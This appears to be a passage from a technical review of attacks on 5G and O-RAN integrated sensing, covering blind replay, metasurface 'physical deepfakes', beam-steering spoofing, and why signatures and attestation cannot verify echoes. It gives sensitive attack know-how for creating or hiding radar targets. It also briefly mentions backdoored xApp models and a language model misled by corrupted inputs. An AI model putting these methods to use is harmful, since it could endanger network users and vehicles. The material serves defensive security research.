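A strong false signal can hide a real object without removing its echo. Detectors like the one in Saifullin and colleagues' radar compare each cell of the map with the average of its neighbours, because the noise level varies from place to place. Suppose a cell must be 15 times stronger than that average to count as a detection. If the average is 1, a real echo of 40 passes. But some of the false signal's energy spills into other cells, and if this raises the average around the object to 4, the threshold rises to 60 and the detector misses the object.

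The false signal can also distort the map by disturbing the receiver's timing or tuning. OFDM keeps its subcarriers apart only while the receiver is aligned with the signal. If the receiver aligns with a false signal instead, the genuine echoes blur into one another.

### Why the source of the timing matters

Bistatic sensing has an extra weakness because the receiver has to take its timing from the air. It usually treats the signal that came straight from the transmitter as its zero point and measures everything else against it. If a replayed copy is stronger than the direct signal, the receiver may take the copy for the direct path. Every real object then moves, as Bartoletti, Focarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Blind Full-Frame Replay Attacks on OFDM-Based ISAC Systems*, show with the standard formula for the distance from receiver to object:

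$$r = \frac{S^2 - L^2}{2\,(S - L\cos\theta)}.$$

$S$ is the length of the path from the transmitter to the object to the receiver, $L$ is the length of the direct path, and $\theta$ is the angle at the receiver between the transmitter and the object. With $S = 200$ metres, $L = 120$ metres and $\theta = 90^\circ$, the object is 64 metres away. If a false direct path makes $L$ appear to be 160 metres, the formula gives 36 metres. If it makes $L$ appear longer than $S$, the formula gives a negative distance.

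In monostatic sensing, the receiver shares the transmitter's clock and has the signal's transmission time, so a replayed copy cannot move the zero point. The copy can still add false objects and hide weak ones. Saifullin and colleagues' prototype is monostatic, and Lindenschmitt and colleagues' design would be too with its listening unit at the same site. Choosing bistatic sensing to avoid self-interference therefore increases exposure to false timing.

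### The first studies assumed a well-informed attacker

Argyriou (2023), in *False Target Detection in OFDM-based Joint RADAR-Communication Systems*, describes a car that uses a Wi-Fi-type signal as radar. The attacker receives and decodes the signal, then re-encodes and transmits it so that it resembles an echo. Argyriou assumes that the attacker decodes without error, which he considers realistic over short distances. He uses a simulation to test a detector for such echoes, so he does not report how often a radar without the detector would accept the false object. He also does not examine the data link.

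*A Replay Attack Against ISAC Based on OFDM* (Chrysanidis, Liu and Argyriou, 2024) studies the attack rather than its detection. According to Bartoletti and colleagues' summary, the attacker must synchronise with the genuine transmitter to replay the signal with chosen delays and frequency shifts.

Yildirim, Keskin and colleagues (2025), in *OFDM-based JCAS under Attack*, tested the idea on real hardware, using bistatic Wi-Fi sensing between two devices. JCAS, joint communication and sensing, is another name for ISAC. The attacker has to know the sensing parameters, such as the bandwidth and the interval between transmissions, but someone within range can overhear these because the two devices agree on them without encryption. Deceiving a radar in this way had traditionally required costly specialised hardware, but they used ordinary software-defined radios.

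In Yildirim and colleagues' simulations, the attack failed when the genuine signal was stronger, because the receiver stayed aligned with it. When the false signal was clearly stronger, the receiver usually detected the false object and missed the real ones. In the indoor experiment, a metal fan with turning blades was the real moving object, and the false object appeared at the intended 10 metres and 5 metres per second. In some runs the fan's echoes smeared into streaks across all distances, and in others copies of them appeared in the wrong places. The room's walls and furniture also left displaced traces on the map, which were absent from the simulations. A receiver could detect signs of the attack by checking for either the distorted fan echoes or the displaced traces.

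The experiment did not measure the effect on data traffic. Wi-Fi devices sense with special packets that carry no user data, so the results do not show what happens when data and sensing depend on the same transmission.

### Replaying the signal without reading it

Researchers often regarded replay against 5G and 6G sensing as impractical, or possible only for a very capable attacker. Changing the shared signal in the air seemed likely to garble the data too, which would reveal the attack. To alter the sensing alone, an attacker would apparently have to decode the signal, make a small change, encode it again and retransmit it within a fraction of one OFDM symbol's duration. The attacker would also need the sensing parameters, which Bartoletti and colleagues say real ISAC networks typically conceal.

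Bartoletti and colleagues tested a much cruder method, in which the attacker copies everything in the band and retransmits it slightly later. They call the attack blind because the attacker doesn't decode any of the signal, synchronise to the transmitter or know which parts are used for sensing.

The first simulation had a 5G base station sending data to a phone while the phone looked for echoes from two moving objects. The detector was strict enough that noise alone would cause a false detection in only about seven of every million maps. When an attacker sent a weak copy of the signal, the phone detected a false object alongside the two real ones. With the attacker at the closest position, strengthening the copy reduced the probability of detecting the real objects from 98% to 54% and then to 10%. When the attacker was four times as far away, the real objects were still detectable about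 half the time, even with the strongest copy. When the attacker sent two copies, the phone usually reported more objects than with one, and at high strength it reported only the false ones.

In the same simulations, a copy strong enough to hide the real objects caused no data errors. Errors appeared only when the copy was far stronger, and the link eventually collapsed.

The second test used a working 5G network and an ordinary smartphone in an indoor laboratory. No sensing signals are standardised yet, so Bartoletti and colleagues sensed with the reference signals that 5G already has for positioning and channel measurement. On the downlink, from base station to phone, a separate receiver beside the phone made the range-Doppler map. Without the attack, the map showed the direct path and one still reflector about 7 metres away. With the attack, it also showed an object about 1,150 metres away,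 far outside the laboratory, moving at about 5 metres per second.

As the copy grew stronger, the phone's ratio of signal to interference and noise fell from 21 decibels to −5, although the measured strength of the base station's signal hardly changed. The network responded as it would to poor reception and switched to an encoding that carries half as many bits per symbol. The data rate fell in steps, but the phone stayed connected.

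On the uplink, the base station measured both the phone's data rate and the path its signal had taken. The data rate dropped sharply and then partly recovered, because the base station aligned itself with the copy and treated it as the phone's signal. The quality of the signal used for sensing also fell, from 10.9 decibels when the false path first appeared to −7.1, and then rose to 0.4. The uplink result matters most for O-RAN because the false path appears in the base station's own measurements.

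Bartoletti and colleagues say the attack leaves communication uninterrupted. This fits the simulations better than the laboratory test, where the user's connection would have worked but been noticeably slower, because at −5 decibels interference and noise together are about three times as strong as the wanted signal. The laboratory test included no moving object to hide, so it provides physical evidence only that the attack can create a false object. The evidence that it can hide a real one comes from simulation. The simulations and the laboratory test were both bistatic, so the argument about false and hidden objects rests on analysis for a base station that senses with its own transmission.

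### Why the data link keeps working

The expectation that a false echo would break the link overlooked how a phone handles reflections. A signal in a street reaches the phone several times, directly and by way of walls and vehicles, and the receiver has to cope with the mixture. A replayed copy of the whole signal is one more reflection. On a single subcarrier, with $X$ for the transmitted symbol,

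$$Y = (H + H_a)\,X + \text{noise},$$

where $H$ is the combined effect of the genuine paths and $H_a$ that of the path through the attacker. Part of every transmission is known in advance, so the receiver can work out the sum $H + H_a$ and divide by it to recover the data. If $H$ is 1 and $H_a$ is 0.5, everything arrives 1.5 times as strong, and the receiver corrects for it without any need to know why.

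Sensing uses the same equation but divides by the known symbol $X$ to measure the paths, $H + H_a$. The attacker's path therefore doesn't harm the data receiver, which removes it, but the sensing receiver reports it as a target. The messages themselves are genuine, so they also pass every cryptographic check.

An attacker who alters the symbols changes $X$ and damages the data, as the earlier expectation assumed. Replaying only parts of a transmission also requires precise timing, because a small error makes the copied part collide with genuine data. A copy of the whole transmission includes the synchronisation and reference signals in their proper places, so a receiver can interpret it even when it arrives late.

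The copy still degrades the link somewhat. It strengthens some subcarriers and weakens others, depending on whether it arrives in phase with the original signal on each one. Each OFDM symbol begins with a short guard interval, the *cyclic prefix*, which repeats the end of the symbol. A copy that arrives within this interval does little harm, but a later one overlaps the next symbol and acts as interference. In the laboratory, the connection failed only when the copy was both later than this interval and sufficiently strong.

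A slower connection or worse signal quality on the data link can still be evidence of an attack. But passing traffic, walls and other users cause the same problems every day, and a working link no longer proves that the echoes are real.

### Reflecting a recorded event

A reconfigurable intelligent surface (RIS), also called a metasurface, only changes how an existing signal bounces off it, whereas a relay receives and transmits. The RIS is a flat panel of many small reflectors, each of which can switch electronically between reflecting a wave unchanged and reflecting it inverted. Switching them in different patterns changes the combined reflection that reaches a receiver. In vehicle tracking, *Sensing Safety Analysis for Vehicular Networks with Integrated Sensing and Communication (ISAC)* (2025) analyses spoofing by a hostile RIS aimed at a roadside unit.

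Earlier attacks with such panels imitated one feature of an event, such as the frequency shift of a moving person. The attacker had to know which feature the sensing software used, and the rest of the signal did not match the imitated event. In November 2026, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues showed that a panel can reproduce a whole recorded event, with matching changes over time, frequency and antennas (*Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*). They call this a physical deepfake.

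Kortz and colleagues tested the attack on indoor Wi-Fi sensing, in which one device detects people from changes in another device's signal. The attacker knows the room's layout and can place a panel there, but has no access to the sensor and does not know how its software works. To make the panel reproduce a recording, the attacker must first learn how the panel affects the sensor's signal. The researchers compared several kinds of access the attacker could use to learn this. In one, the attacker overhears channel measurements that Wi-Fi devices send each other unencrypted. With this access, the panel misled three published methods for estimating a person's breathing.

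Two harder cases give the attacker no view of the sensor's measurements. A classifier trained only on genuine recordings had to tell five activities apart, such as walking, waving and sitting down, so guessing would be right 20% of the time:

| What the classifier received | Attacker with an extra antenna in the room | Attacker with a replica of the set-up |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own genuine recordings | 92.0% | 92.0% |
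| The attacker's recordings of real activities | 90.7% | 46.7% |
| Physical deepfakes of those recordings | 58.0% | 34.0% |
| Deepfakes with their time order shuffled | 19.3% | 20.7% |

The deepfake figure is the share of deepfakes that the classifier labelled as the activity the attacker intended. The shuffled row shows that the classifier responded to the pattern of movement and not just to a disturbed signal. The replica scored lower partly because of its source material, since the classifier also recognised fewer than half of the attacker's genuine recordings. In both cases, most errors were activities mislabelled as clapping or walking, because imperfections in the imitation look like fast movement and mask slow activities.

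Kortz and colleagues also used the panel to imitate three objects, two of which were cardboard sheets with metal tape in different shapes. The difference between each imitation and its original was less than half the difference between the two most similar objects.

A physical deepfake aims to give the sensor the measurement that a real event would have produced. If the match is close enough, even a perfect model reaches the wrong conclusion. The attacks in the xApp experiments instead made small changes to spectrograms and KPMs that exploited a weakness in a model, so a better model might have resisted them.

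The attack requires a recording of the event, and someone must enter the place to leave a panel near the sensing devices. The surroundings must also stay still, because the prepared patterns go out of date when people or furniture move. An office at night may meet these conditions, but a street in front of a base station rarely will. The study covers short indoor paths, and nobody has yet shown equally close imitation of the echoes a mobile network receives from vehicles or drones. The study is relevant to O-RAN because it shows that a false reflection can be consistent in every feature the software examines.

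| Study | System and test | What the attacker needs | Effect on sensing | Effect on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argyriou | Car with Wi-Fi-type signal; simulation | Ability to decode and re-encode the signal | False object, assumed as the starting point | Not studied |
| Yildirim and colleagues | Wi-Fi sensing; simulation and indoor test | Sensing parameters, which devices exchange unencrypted | False object at the intended place; real one smeared or displaced | Not measured |
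| Bartoletti and colleagues, simulation | 5G base station and phone, bistatic | Position near the receiver; no knowledge of the signal | Detection of real objects down from 98% to 10% | No errors until the copy was far stronger |
| Bartoletti and colleagues, laboratory | Working 5G network and smartphone, bistatic | Same | False moving object at about 1,150 metres | Slower connection that kept running |
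| Kortz and colleagues | Indoor Wi-Fi sensing; laboratory | Access to the room, a recording of the event | 58.0% or 34.0% of imitated activities accepted as intended | Outside the study's focus |

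## Can a false target change resource allocation or security policy?

A false object on a range-Doppler map causes harm only when a person or program acts on it. In their March 2026 survey, Liang and Zhang write that attackers may alter, forge or replay sensing data in the shared waveform and so mislead the RIC about its surroundings. They say the RIC might then allocate resources wrongly or choose the wrong security policy, which in driving or factory control could cause a real-world incident.

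### What the claim rests on

Liang and Zhang's source for the claim itself is *AI-Enhanced Integrated Sensing and Communications* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a review of how machine learning could improve ISAC. In two paragraphs on security threats, Wu and colleagues write that altered inputs, model theft and poisoning may affect the models, and that malicious nodes could tamper with data. They don't mention O-RAN or replayed echoes. They also use "sensing" for any information about places, networks, services and users, so the tampering they describe need not involve radar.

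Wu and colleagues ran one simulation, in which a base station predicts a moving user's radio channel from echoes and aims its beam accordingly. A neural network given a series of echoes came close to the data rate possible with perfect knowledge of the channel, and it outperformed a standard tracking formula, especially at low transmit power. Operators therefore have a good reason to let a learned model act on echoes, but Wu and colleagues did not test false echoes.

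Liang and Zhang also write that research shows traditional security methods, which treat communication and sensing separately, cannot cover such attacks. They cite Qu, Ye and colleagues (2023), *Privacy and Security in Ubiquitous Integrated Sensing and Communication*. Qu and colleagues call for an evaluation of whether existing methods suit ISAC, but do not show that they fall short. Four of the five threats they list concern privacy, eavesdropping or the misuse of data. They give the fifth a single paragraph, reasoning that errors induced in a vehicle network's sensing could cause serious accidents. Their two simulations concern jammers that block eavesdroppers and a RIS that hides a user from unwanted sensing.

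The survey's claim is therefore based on reasoning, not an experiment. Elsewhere in the survey, Liang and Zhang cite experiments in which altered KPMs, spectrograms or observations led to worse allocation, but the attacker in those experiments changed stored data or a simulated agent's inputs and did not use a false echo. They also wrongly credit Sapavath and colleagues with corrupting a reinforcement-learning xApp during training. That study altered the live images that an interference classifier read.

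In *Trustworthy GenAI over 6G*, Bui, Trinh and Kim (2025) extend this reasoning to a scenario in which replayed signals make a digital twin (a computer model that tracks a real place) inaccurate. A language model then relies on the inaccurate twin and issues bad commands to drones or vehicles. They acknowledge that empirical tests of such chains are still limited. Their experiment alters the inputs of a language model that chooses antenna positions, and it does not involve echoes.

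### A false track that lowers a car's data rate

The closest measured case is a simulation in *Analysis and Detection of RIS-based Spoofing in Integrated Sensing and Communication (ISAC)* (Shui, Chou and colleagues, 2025). A roadside unit, a small base station for passing vehicles, measures a car's distance, speed and direction from its echoes and uses the results to keep a narrow beam on the car. The attacker's RIS, placed near the road, adds a reflection with a false Doppler shift to the car's real echo.

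Shui and colleagues assume an attacker who learns the car's true position and speed by listening to its transmissions and can calculate what the roadside unit will measure. The attacker needs no access to the unit itself. A learned program chooses false speeds that keep the car's track plausible, without impossible acceleration or jumps. The roadside unit measures the car's distance correctly but gets its speed and direction wrong, and no extra object appears on the map.

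The beam follows a fixed rule. If $\hat\theta$ is the measured angle between the road and the direction of the car, $\hat v$ the measured speed, $d$ the distance and $T$ the time between updates, the next beam points at

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \hat\theta - \frac{\hat v\,T\sin\hat\theta}{d}.$$

Suppose the car is 20 metres away, directly opposite the roadside unit, and travels at 10 metres per second. With an update every 10 milliseconds, the beam should turn by about 0.3 degrees each time. If the roadside unit estimates the speed at 60 metres per second, it turns the beam by 1.7 degrees instead. Any error in the measured angle causes an equal error in the beam's direction. As the beam drifts off the car, the real echo weakens, which makes the next measurement easier to falsify. Errors can therefore build up until the roadside unit loses track of the car.

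Shui and colleagues first looked at a single update, with a car travelling at 10 metres per second. When the beam pointed almost straight at the car, the attack failed. When the beam was 3.1 degrees off, the attacker could make the measured speed anything from 0.1 to 60 metres per second. The measured angle moved from 81.9 degrees to about 92 degrees. Shui and colleagues report an 11-degree error, but the two angles are about 10 degrees apart.

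The beam is so narrow that, by their own beam formula, a car 3.1 degrees from the centre, a misalignment they describe as small, receives only about a fortieth of the peak power. The roadside unit has therefore nearly missed the car before the attack takes effect. The size of the angle error also depends heavily on the set-up. *Sensing Safety Analysis for Vehicular Networks with Integrated Sensing and Communication (ISAC)*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, found errors of up to 65 degrees with a beam 5 degrees off.

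The 28% loss of data rate and the 11-degree error come from different events. The loss comes from a separate simulation that follows the car over many updates. During the first 25 updates, while the car was near the panel, the angle error reached 0.6 radians, or about 34 degrees. The car's data rate was up to 28% lower than with accurate tracking. Later the error stayed between about −6 and 7 degrees, and the loss ranged from 0.3 to 2.5 bits per second per hertz, which would be 30 to 250 megabits per second on a 100-megahertz channel.

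The loss is only 28%, even though the beam points 34 degrees away from the car, because the achievable rate grows with the logarithm of signal power. Cutting the signal power to a fortieth lowers the rate by 40%, from 13.3 to 8.0 bits per second per hertz, if the signal starts 10,000 times as strong as the noise, and by 73%, from 6.7 to 1.8, if it starts only 100 times as strong. Cars with weaker connections could therefore lose a larger share than the simulated one did.

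The simulation measures the effect on the user. According to Shui and colleagues, earlier studies of sensing attacks usually reported theoretical limits on accuracy instead. Such a limit describes how widely measurements scatter, but a beam controller makes errors when the measurements centre on a false value.

The result is still weak evidence about learned controllers, because the beam follows a formula and the simulation has no RIC. The simulation also assumes an idealised panel and uses perfect tracking as its baseline, which no real system achieves. An O-RAN network would probably not choose the beam in the RIC either, because the roadside unit updates its beam every 10 milliseconds, and some reports in Baena and colleagues' prototype took longer than that to reach the xApp. A dApp in the base station would be a more natural place to do it. As a defence, Shui and colleagues propose a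 detector that learns what normal driving looks like.

### The steps from echo to harm

For a false echo to do harm through a RIC, it has to reach the receiver, pass the detector, appear in a report to the controller, change the controller's decision and leave users worse off. The evidence for these steps comes from different systems:

| Step | Closest evidence | Kind of test | What the test leaves out |
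|---|---|---|---|
| False echo reaches the receiver | Bartoletti and colleagues on 5G; Yildirim and colleagues and Kortz and colleagues on Wi-Fi | Over the air, indoors | Outdoor networks, and a base station that senses with its own echoes |
| Receiver accepts it as an object or event | The same three studies | Over the air, indoors | Checks against other stations |
| Report reaches the RIC | Saifullin and colleagues | Over the air, genuine echoes only | False detections |
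| Controller decides wrongly | Shui and colleagues | Simulation | A learned controller, a RIC |
| | Chiejina and colleagues | Radio testbed, data altered in the database | Echoes |
| Users get worse service | Shui and colleagues | Simulation | A RIC |
| | Chiejina and colleagues | Radio testbed with a jammer | Echoes |

The experiments with false echoes did not include a RIC, and other experiments misled xApps without using echoes. Evidence for each step does not show that the whole sequence works. If each of the five steps had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed only about 33% of the time.

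The report to the RIC is the easiest gap to fill by reasoning. A false detection that the receiver had accepted would be in the same list as the real ones, with nothing to mark it as false. A receiver is less certain to accept a false detection in a real network than in a laboratory. In Bartoletti and colleagues' test, the false object appeared far outside the room, so software that knew the building's size could have rejected it. Mollén's simulation requires reports from three transmission points, and a similar rule could reject a false object that appeared at only one or two of them.

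The largest gap in the evidence is how a false target would affect the controller's decision. A learned model that uses a series of echoes might smooth out a brief false reading, or it might follow a plausible false track more closely than a simple formula would. Wu and colleagues simulated such a model only with genuine echoes.

### Resource allocation

Beam steering decides where a base station sends its power. Resource allocation in the narrower sense divides time, frequency and power among users. Shui and colleagues did not simulate this. Their scenario has one car, so no other user could gain or lose resources.

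The evidence that false data can distort allocation among users comes from inputs other than sensed targets. Ergu and colleagues' simulated agent made far fewer successful allocations when its observations of channel quality, data rates and queue lengths were altered. A false target could affect an allocation model only if the model took as input a list of detected objects or results derived from one. Liang and Zhang write that the RIC typically schedules ISAC functions, but this describes research designs, not commercial networks.

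Those designs suggest how an object on the map could affect users. Wu and colleagues explain that when a sensing target is not also a phone or other user, the base station has to split its signal into several beams, which weakens the signal for its users. An xApp in Baena and colleagues' proposal could also order more frequent sensing. A false target could therefore use up power or time meant for data, although the loss might be small. If a base station used a tenth of its power to track an object, a user with a strong signal would lose about 0.15 bits per second per hertz. A larger loss would require many false objects or a controller that reacts strongly to one. Nobody has measured either case in the published work described here.

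In Bartoletti and colleagues' laboratory, a replayed signal led a working network to move a phone to a slower encoding, but the cause was the signal's interference, not the false object. A controller that reads both KPMs and echoes could respond to either, so a change in its allocation during a replay would not by itself show that the false object had misled it.

Liang and Zhang add that any security check has to fit within the near-real-time RIC's control loop. For services that need very short delays, checking every report thoroughly could do more harm than an occasional wrong allocation.

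### Security policy

The claim about security policy has even less support, partly because Liang and Zhang do not say which policies they mean. They could mean blocking a device, restricting access to an area or responding to a suspected jammer. A false target could affect these actions only if the network's rules for them depended on sensing data.

Qu and colleagues propose a system of this kind. A trusted organisation would run AI software that detects anomalies, predicts threats, adjusts access rules and directs friendly jammers, which transmit interference at suspected eavesdroppers. In their simulation, more than two jammers greatly reduced successful eavesdropping, and the benefit levelled off beyond eight. The jammers also noticeably affected legitimate users, though better placement reduced this effect, so an unnecessary response could harm the people it is meant to protect. Qu and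 colleagues did not test how often the software would respond to nonexistent threats.

A security system can also fail by not responding. Shui and colleagues describe earlier research on a base station that scans with its beam to find jammers and then adapts its transmissions, as well as a study of a jammer designed to avoid such detection. The closest experiment in O-RAN is by Chiejina and colleagues, who altered data on a working testbed to hide a real jammer from an xApp. Their test shows that false data can suppress a protective response, although the attacker needed write access to the database, not just a radio transmitter.

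Mistakes in security policy could also last longer than mistakes in allocation. A near-real-time controller can correct a wrong allocation when the next accurate report arrives, often within a second, but a blocked device may stay blocked until someone reviews the decision. In the drone trials, people still decided how to respond.

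## What do authentication and attestation prove about a measurement?

Mobile networks already have tools against false messages: certificates, encryption, access rules and, more recently, attestation. These would have stopped several published attacks, above all those in which a malicious xApp overwrote records in the shared database. But each tool covers only part of the route that a measurement takes:

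$$s_t \;\to\; y_t \;\to\; r_t \;\to\; o_t$$

Let $s_t$ be the true state of the network and its surroundings, $y_t$ what the base station's equipment picks up, $r_t$ the report the base station sends, and $o_t$ the record the controller reads. Encryption, sequence numbers and access rules can show that $o_t$ is the same as $r_t$. Attestation gives evidence that approved software computed $r_t$ from $y_t$. None of these tools can show that $y_t$ matches $s_t$, and the record is true only if all three steps from $s_t$ to $o_t$ are sound.

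ISAC makes the unprotected step more important. Thapa and Nepal (2025) argue in *Future G Network's New Reality* that ISAC shifts the main security concern from protecting data to protecting the network's picture of the physical world.

### Messages on the E2 link

When an E2 node connects to the near-real-time RIC, each side presents a certificate, a file in which a trusted authority has signed that side's public key. Each then proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two agree on temporary keys. IPsec uses these keys to encrypt every packet and attach a code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes a packet on the way, its code no longer matches and the receiver discards the packet.

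Certificate-based authentication stops attackers on the E2 link and keeps out equipment without a valid certificate. It does not stop a genuine node's dishonest owner or an intruder who can use its key.

IPsec also numbers the packets, and the receiver rejects any packet whose number it has already accepted or is far behind the latest. An attacker who captures a report at night therefore cannot resend the same packet at noon. But the number identifies only the packet, so if a faulty or dishonest node puts last night's measurements into a new packet, that packet gets a new number and the receiver accepts it. A timestamp inside the report helps if the RIC compares it with its own clock, but the node writes the timestamp, so a dishonest node can falsify it. IPsec also ends at the RIC, so its numbering does not prevent the reuse of old records in the shared database.

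### The fronthaul and its optional controls

The O-RAN Alliance (2025) sets out the controls for each interface in its annual security update. Besides IPsec, they include TLS, which also protects web pages; SSH, a protocol for remote administration; and MACsec, which encrypts and authenticates traffic on a single Ethernet link. PDCP is the part of a phone's connection that encrypts its packets.

| Link | What it carries | Control against alteration | Control against replay |
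|---|---|---|---|
| E2 | KPMs, control commands | IPsec | IPsec |
| A1 | Policies | TLS | TLS |
| Fronthaul, management | Settings of the radio unit | TLS or SSH | TLS or SSH |
| Fronthaul, user data | Radio samples | PDCP for phones' packets; MACsec optional | PDCP for phones' packets |
| Fronthaul, control | Beam and scheduling instructions | MACsec optional | None listed |
| Fronthaul, timing | Clock messages | MACsec optional | None listed |

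The optional controls are on the fronthaul, the link that matters most for echoes, which carries radio samples before any software has turned them into distances and speeds. PDCP protects the contents of phones' packets but not a signal's delay or phase, so only MACsec would protect the part of the samples that sensing uses. 802.1X, another fronthaul control, checks a device's identity when someone plugs it into a network port, but the Alliance points out that this does not authenticate the data that then flow through the port.

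The timing messages matter too, because a clock error becomes a distance error in bistatic sensing. *Closing the Visibility Gap* (Yu, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which attackers on unprotected fronthaul links altered beam settings, injected malformed samples or gave false timing. It also reports that operators deploy the optional protection inconsistently. Even a mandatory control may be switched off, and an operator renting capacity on someone else's equipment usually cannot check whether it is on.

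### Signed applications and access to the database

The Alliance requires vendors to sign their applications and the operator's management system to check the signatures. Riggio wrote in 2026 that the specifications do not require signatures on rApp packages, which conflicts with the Alliance's list, where the requirement covers applications in general. A signature prevents anyone from swapping or altering a package between the developer and the operator. It doesn't protect against a dishonest vendor or an intruder who changes the software before the vendor signs it, as happened at SolarWinds, so an xApp containing a backdoored model can have a valid signature.

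Each delivery must also include a signed list of the software's components. An operator could use these lists to find the applications affected by a flaw like the one in Log4j.

Access control governs what an application may do once it is running. Under OAuth 2.0, a common standard, an authorisation server gives each application a token that lists its permissions, and the service it contacts checks the token. In April 2023, Deutsche Telekom published operators' priorities for open networks, which called for certificates and OAuth 2.0 on the near-real-time RIC's interfaces. Such access rules would have blocked the writes that the published database attacks relied on.

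Access rules must still let some program write the measurements. In the open-source RIC, the monitoring xApp writes every KPM, and the token that lets it do so also lets a compromised version of it write false values. Access rules therefore reduce the number of programs that could falsify the database, ideally to one or two that the operator can watch closely. They also protect stored training data from later changes, but they don't catch records that were false when they arrived.

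In 2024 the O-RAN Alliance added a requirement that the near-real-time RIC validate its input on E2. This check can reject a reported cell load of 130%, which is impossible, but not a reported load of 30% when the true load is 90%.

### Attesting the device

Many servers and base stations contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip with a signing key that the machine's ordinary software cannot read. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each program it loads and stores the hash in the chip. A hash is a short, fixed-length code that changes if the program changes even slightly. To check the machine, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip signs this number together with the stored hashes, and the verifier compares the hashes with those of the approved software. An old answer fails because it contains the wrong random number.

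Attestation can detect that an attacker has changed the software in a base station, an attack that encryption does not prevent. It covers only the parts that the machine hashes, and a check at start-up gives little evidence of what happens to a program afterwards.

Yu and colleagues extended this idea from programs to settings, and from start-up to continuous operation. They designed their framework for networks in which tenant operators share radio units that someone else runs. They criticize current O-RAN security for checking a component's identity and permissions but not whether it then follows the rules. This criticism applies more to O-RAN's controls than to the principle of zero trust, since one of the seven tenets that the Alliance took from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is that an operator monitors the integrity of all its equipment.

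In this design, a program called the Trusted Reporter runs beside the software that controls the radio unit. It records the unit's settings, access permissions, firmware version and timing parameters, whether fronthaul protection is on, and some live control information, such as beam numbers. It also records which KPMs the unit has to report, how often and to whom. It doesn't block anything, so it adds little delay to the radio's work.

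The reporter builds a Merkle tree by hashing each item, then hashing the results in pairs until a single 256-bit code remains. Building the tree for 50 items takes 102 hashes, but updating it after one item changes takes only 7. The TPM signs the final code together with a timestamp, a random number and the device's identity. The reporter then sends the signed code to a repository, an rApp in the operator's management system. A tenant recalculates the code from the settings it expects. If the two codes differ, something has changed, and the tenant can move its traffic to other cells or stop trusting the unit.

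In the prototype, one cycle with about 50 configuration files took 200 milliseconds on average, of which building the tree took 1.3, signing 139 and verifying 60. Recalculating only part of the tree therefore saves almost no time. With 100 items, a cycle took about 300 milliseconds, the same as Yu and colleagues' example interval between checks. These times exclude network delay. When the researchers altered some of the files, the codes no longer matched.

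Yu and colleagues consider this fast enough for the non-real-time RIC. In the near-real-time RIC, an xApp that acts every 10 milliseconds could make 20 decisions during one cycle. So the framework could detect a changed setting soon after the change, but it could not check each measurement before an xApp used it.

The evidence for the framework is limited. The prototype ran on a desktop computer with a simulated radio unit and a software-emulated TPM, and a real chip might sign at a very different speed. The test included no RIC, xApp or false KPMs, and Yu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. They exclude physical attacks on the radio hardware. They acknowledge that a record of settings cannot capture everything a running system does, and suggest adding anomaly detection.

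### Two false reports that pass the checks

Suppose a cell is using 90% of its capacity and its owner makes it report 30%, much as in Aizikovich and colleagues' experiment. The certificate is valid because the owner holds it legitimately. The packet's authentication code matches because the node computed it from the false figure. The sequence number is new, the timestamp is current, and 30% is a possible load. The steering xApp therefore receives the false figure exactly as the node sent it.

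Attestation might catch this, but only if falsifying the figure requires changing software or settings that the system hashes, and if someone other than the cell's owner decides which versions count as approved. Yu and colleagues name cells with manipulated reports as one of their reasons for building the framework. However, their reporter works in the radio unit and checks how KPM reporting is set up, while the distributed unit counts a cell's load. A correctly configured report can also carry a false value.

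If other evidence later shows that the cell was nearly full, the owner cannot plausibly deny having sent the report, because it is signed. In a shared network with contracts and penalties, this could deter owners from cheating.

Now suppose that the base station is honest, but a relay's delayed copy of its signal creates a false target at 200 metres. The sensing software is the approved version, the settings are correct, and the base station signs the result and sends it once. Every check passes, and this time each is correct about what it tests. The report accurately records what reached the antenna, even though there is no object at 200 metres.

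Replay protection doesn't help, because the attacker replayed the radio signal and not the report. The RIC receives a new message with a correct time of arrival. Attesting the base station more often wouldn't help either, since nothing in it has changed. The signature identifies the honest base station, not the attacker. To detect this attack, the network needs evidence from the signal or from another receiver.

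The dishonest owner corrupts the step from $y_t$ to $r_t$, where attestation might help. The relay corrupts the earlier step from $s_t$ to $y_t$, which keys and hashes cannot protect.

### Which requirements apply today

The O-RAN Alliance's threat model is informative, while its binding controls are in a separate specification of security requirements. That specification now includes requirements for machine learning, following a 2024 review that added 39 AI-related threats to the threat model. They cover authentication and authorisation for access to models, model integrity, secure data sourcing and poisoning prevention. The security update lists these measures but does not explain how an operator would show that they work.

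The Alliance also compared its requirements with a model from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that ranks zero-trust systems in four stages: traditional, initial, advanced and optimal. The requirements for most parts of O-RAN were consistent with the initial stage, with gaps that included automated access management and secure deployment. For 2025 the Alliance planned a team on continuous security monitoring, the kind of control that Yu and colleagues find missing.

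ETSI republishes the Alliance's specifications after a delay. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) appeared in June and reproduces version 9.01, although the Alliance had reached version 11 in February. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Protocols Specifications* (2025) is similarly behind. An operator that writes the ETSI editions into a contract may therefore require older controls than it expects.

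### False echoes at 3GPP and ETSI

3GPP's security group is studying how to protect drone detection by base stations. The February 2026 draft of its *Study on Security and Privacy Aspects of Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026) calls for integrity, confidentiality and replay protection on the link between the base station and the core network function that processes sensing data. Three proposed solutions would provide these with existing protocols such as IPsec. *Conclusion for KI #2 in TR 33.777* (2026), a proposal from OPPO, ZTE, Huawei and Xiaomi, would have made this approach the study's conclusion on the issue, but the group did not adopt it at its February meeting. These protections would cover the report on its way to the core network, not the echo or a report sent to a RIC.

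The same draft treats false echoes as a separate issue. NTT DOCOMO and CableLabs raised it in *pCR KI on active attacks* (November 2025), arguing that drone detection is mission critical, so its results must match reality. The draft describes an attacker who makes a nonexistent drone appear or hides a real one. It leaves the feasibility of the attack, the description of the threat and the security requirements for further study, and lists no solution.

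Some companies wanted to close the issue. In *Update to Key Issue #4* (2026), Xiaomi, Huawei, ZTE and OPPO called the attacks "operationally infeasible". They argued that attackers would not know the sensing parameters or the state of the radio channel, that drowning out a real echo would be easy to notice, and that several base stations sensing together would be harder to deceive. They also argued that interference threatens all wireless systems, not just ISAC. *Conclude to the Key Issues of signal attacks* (2026), from Huawei, HiSilicon and ZTE, proposed that the current release needed no binding rules.

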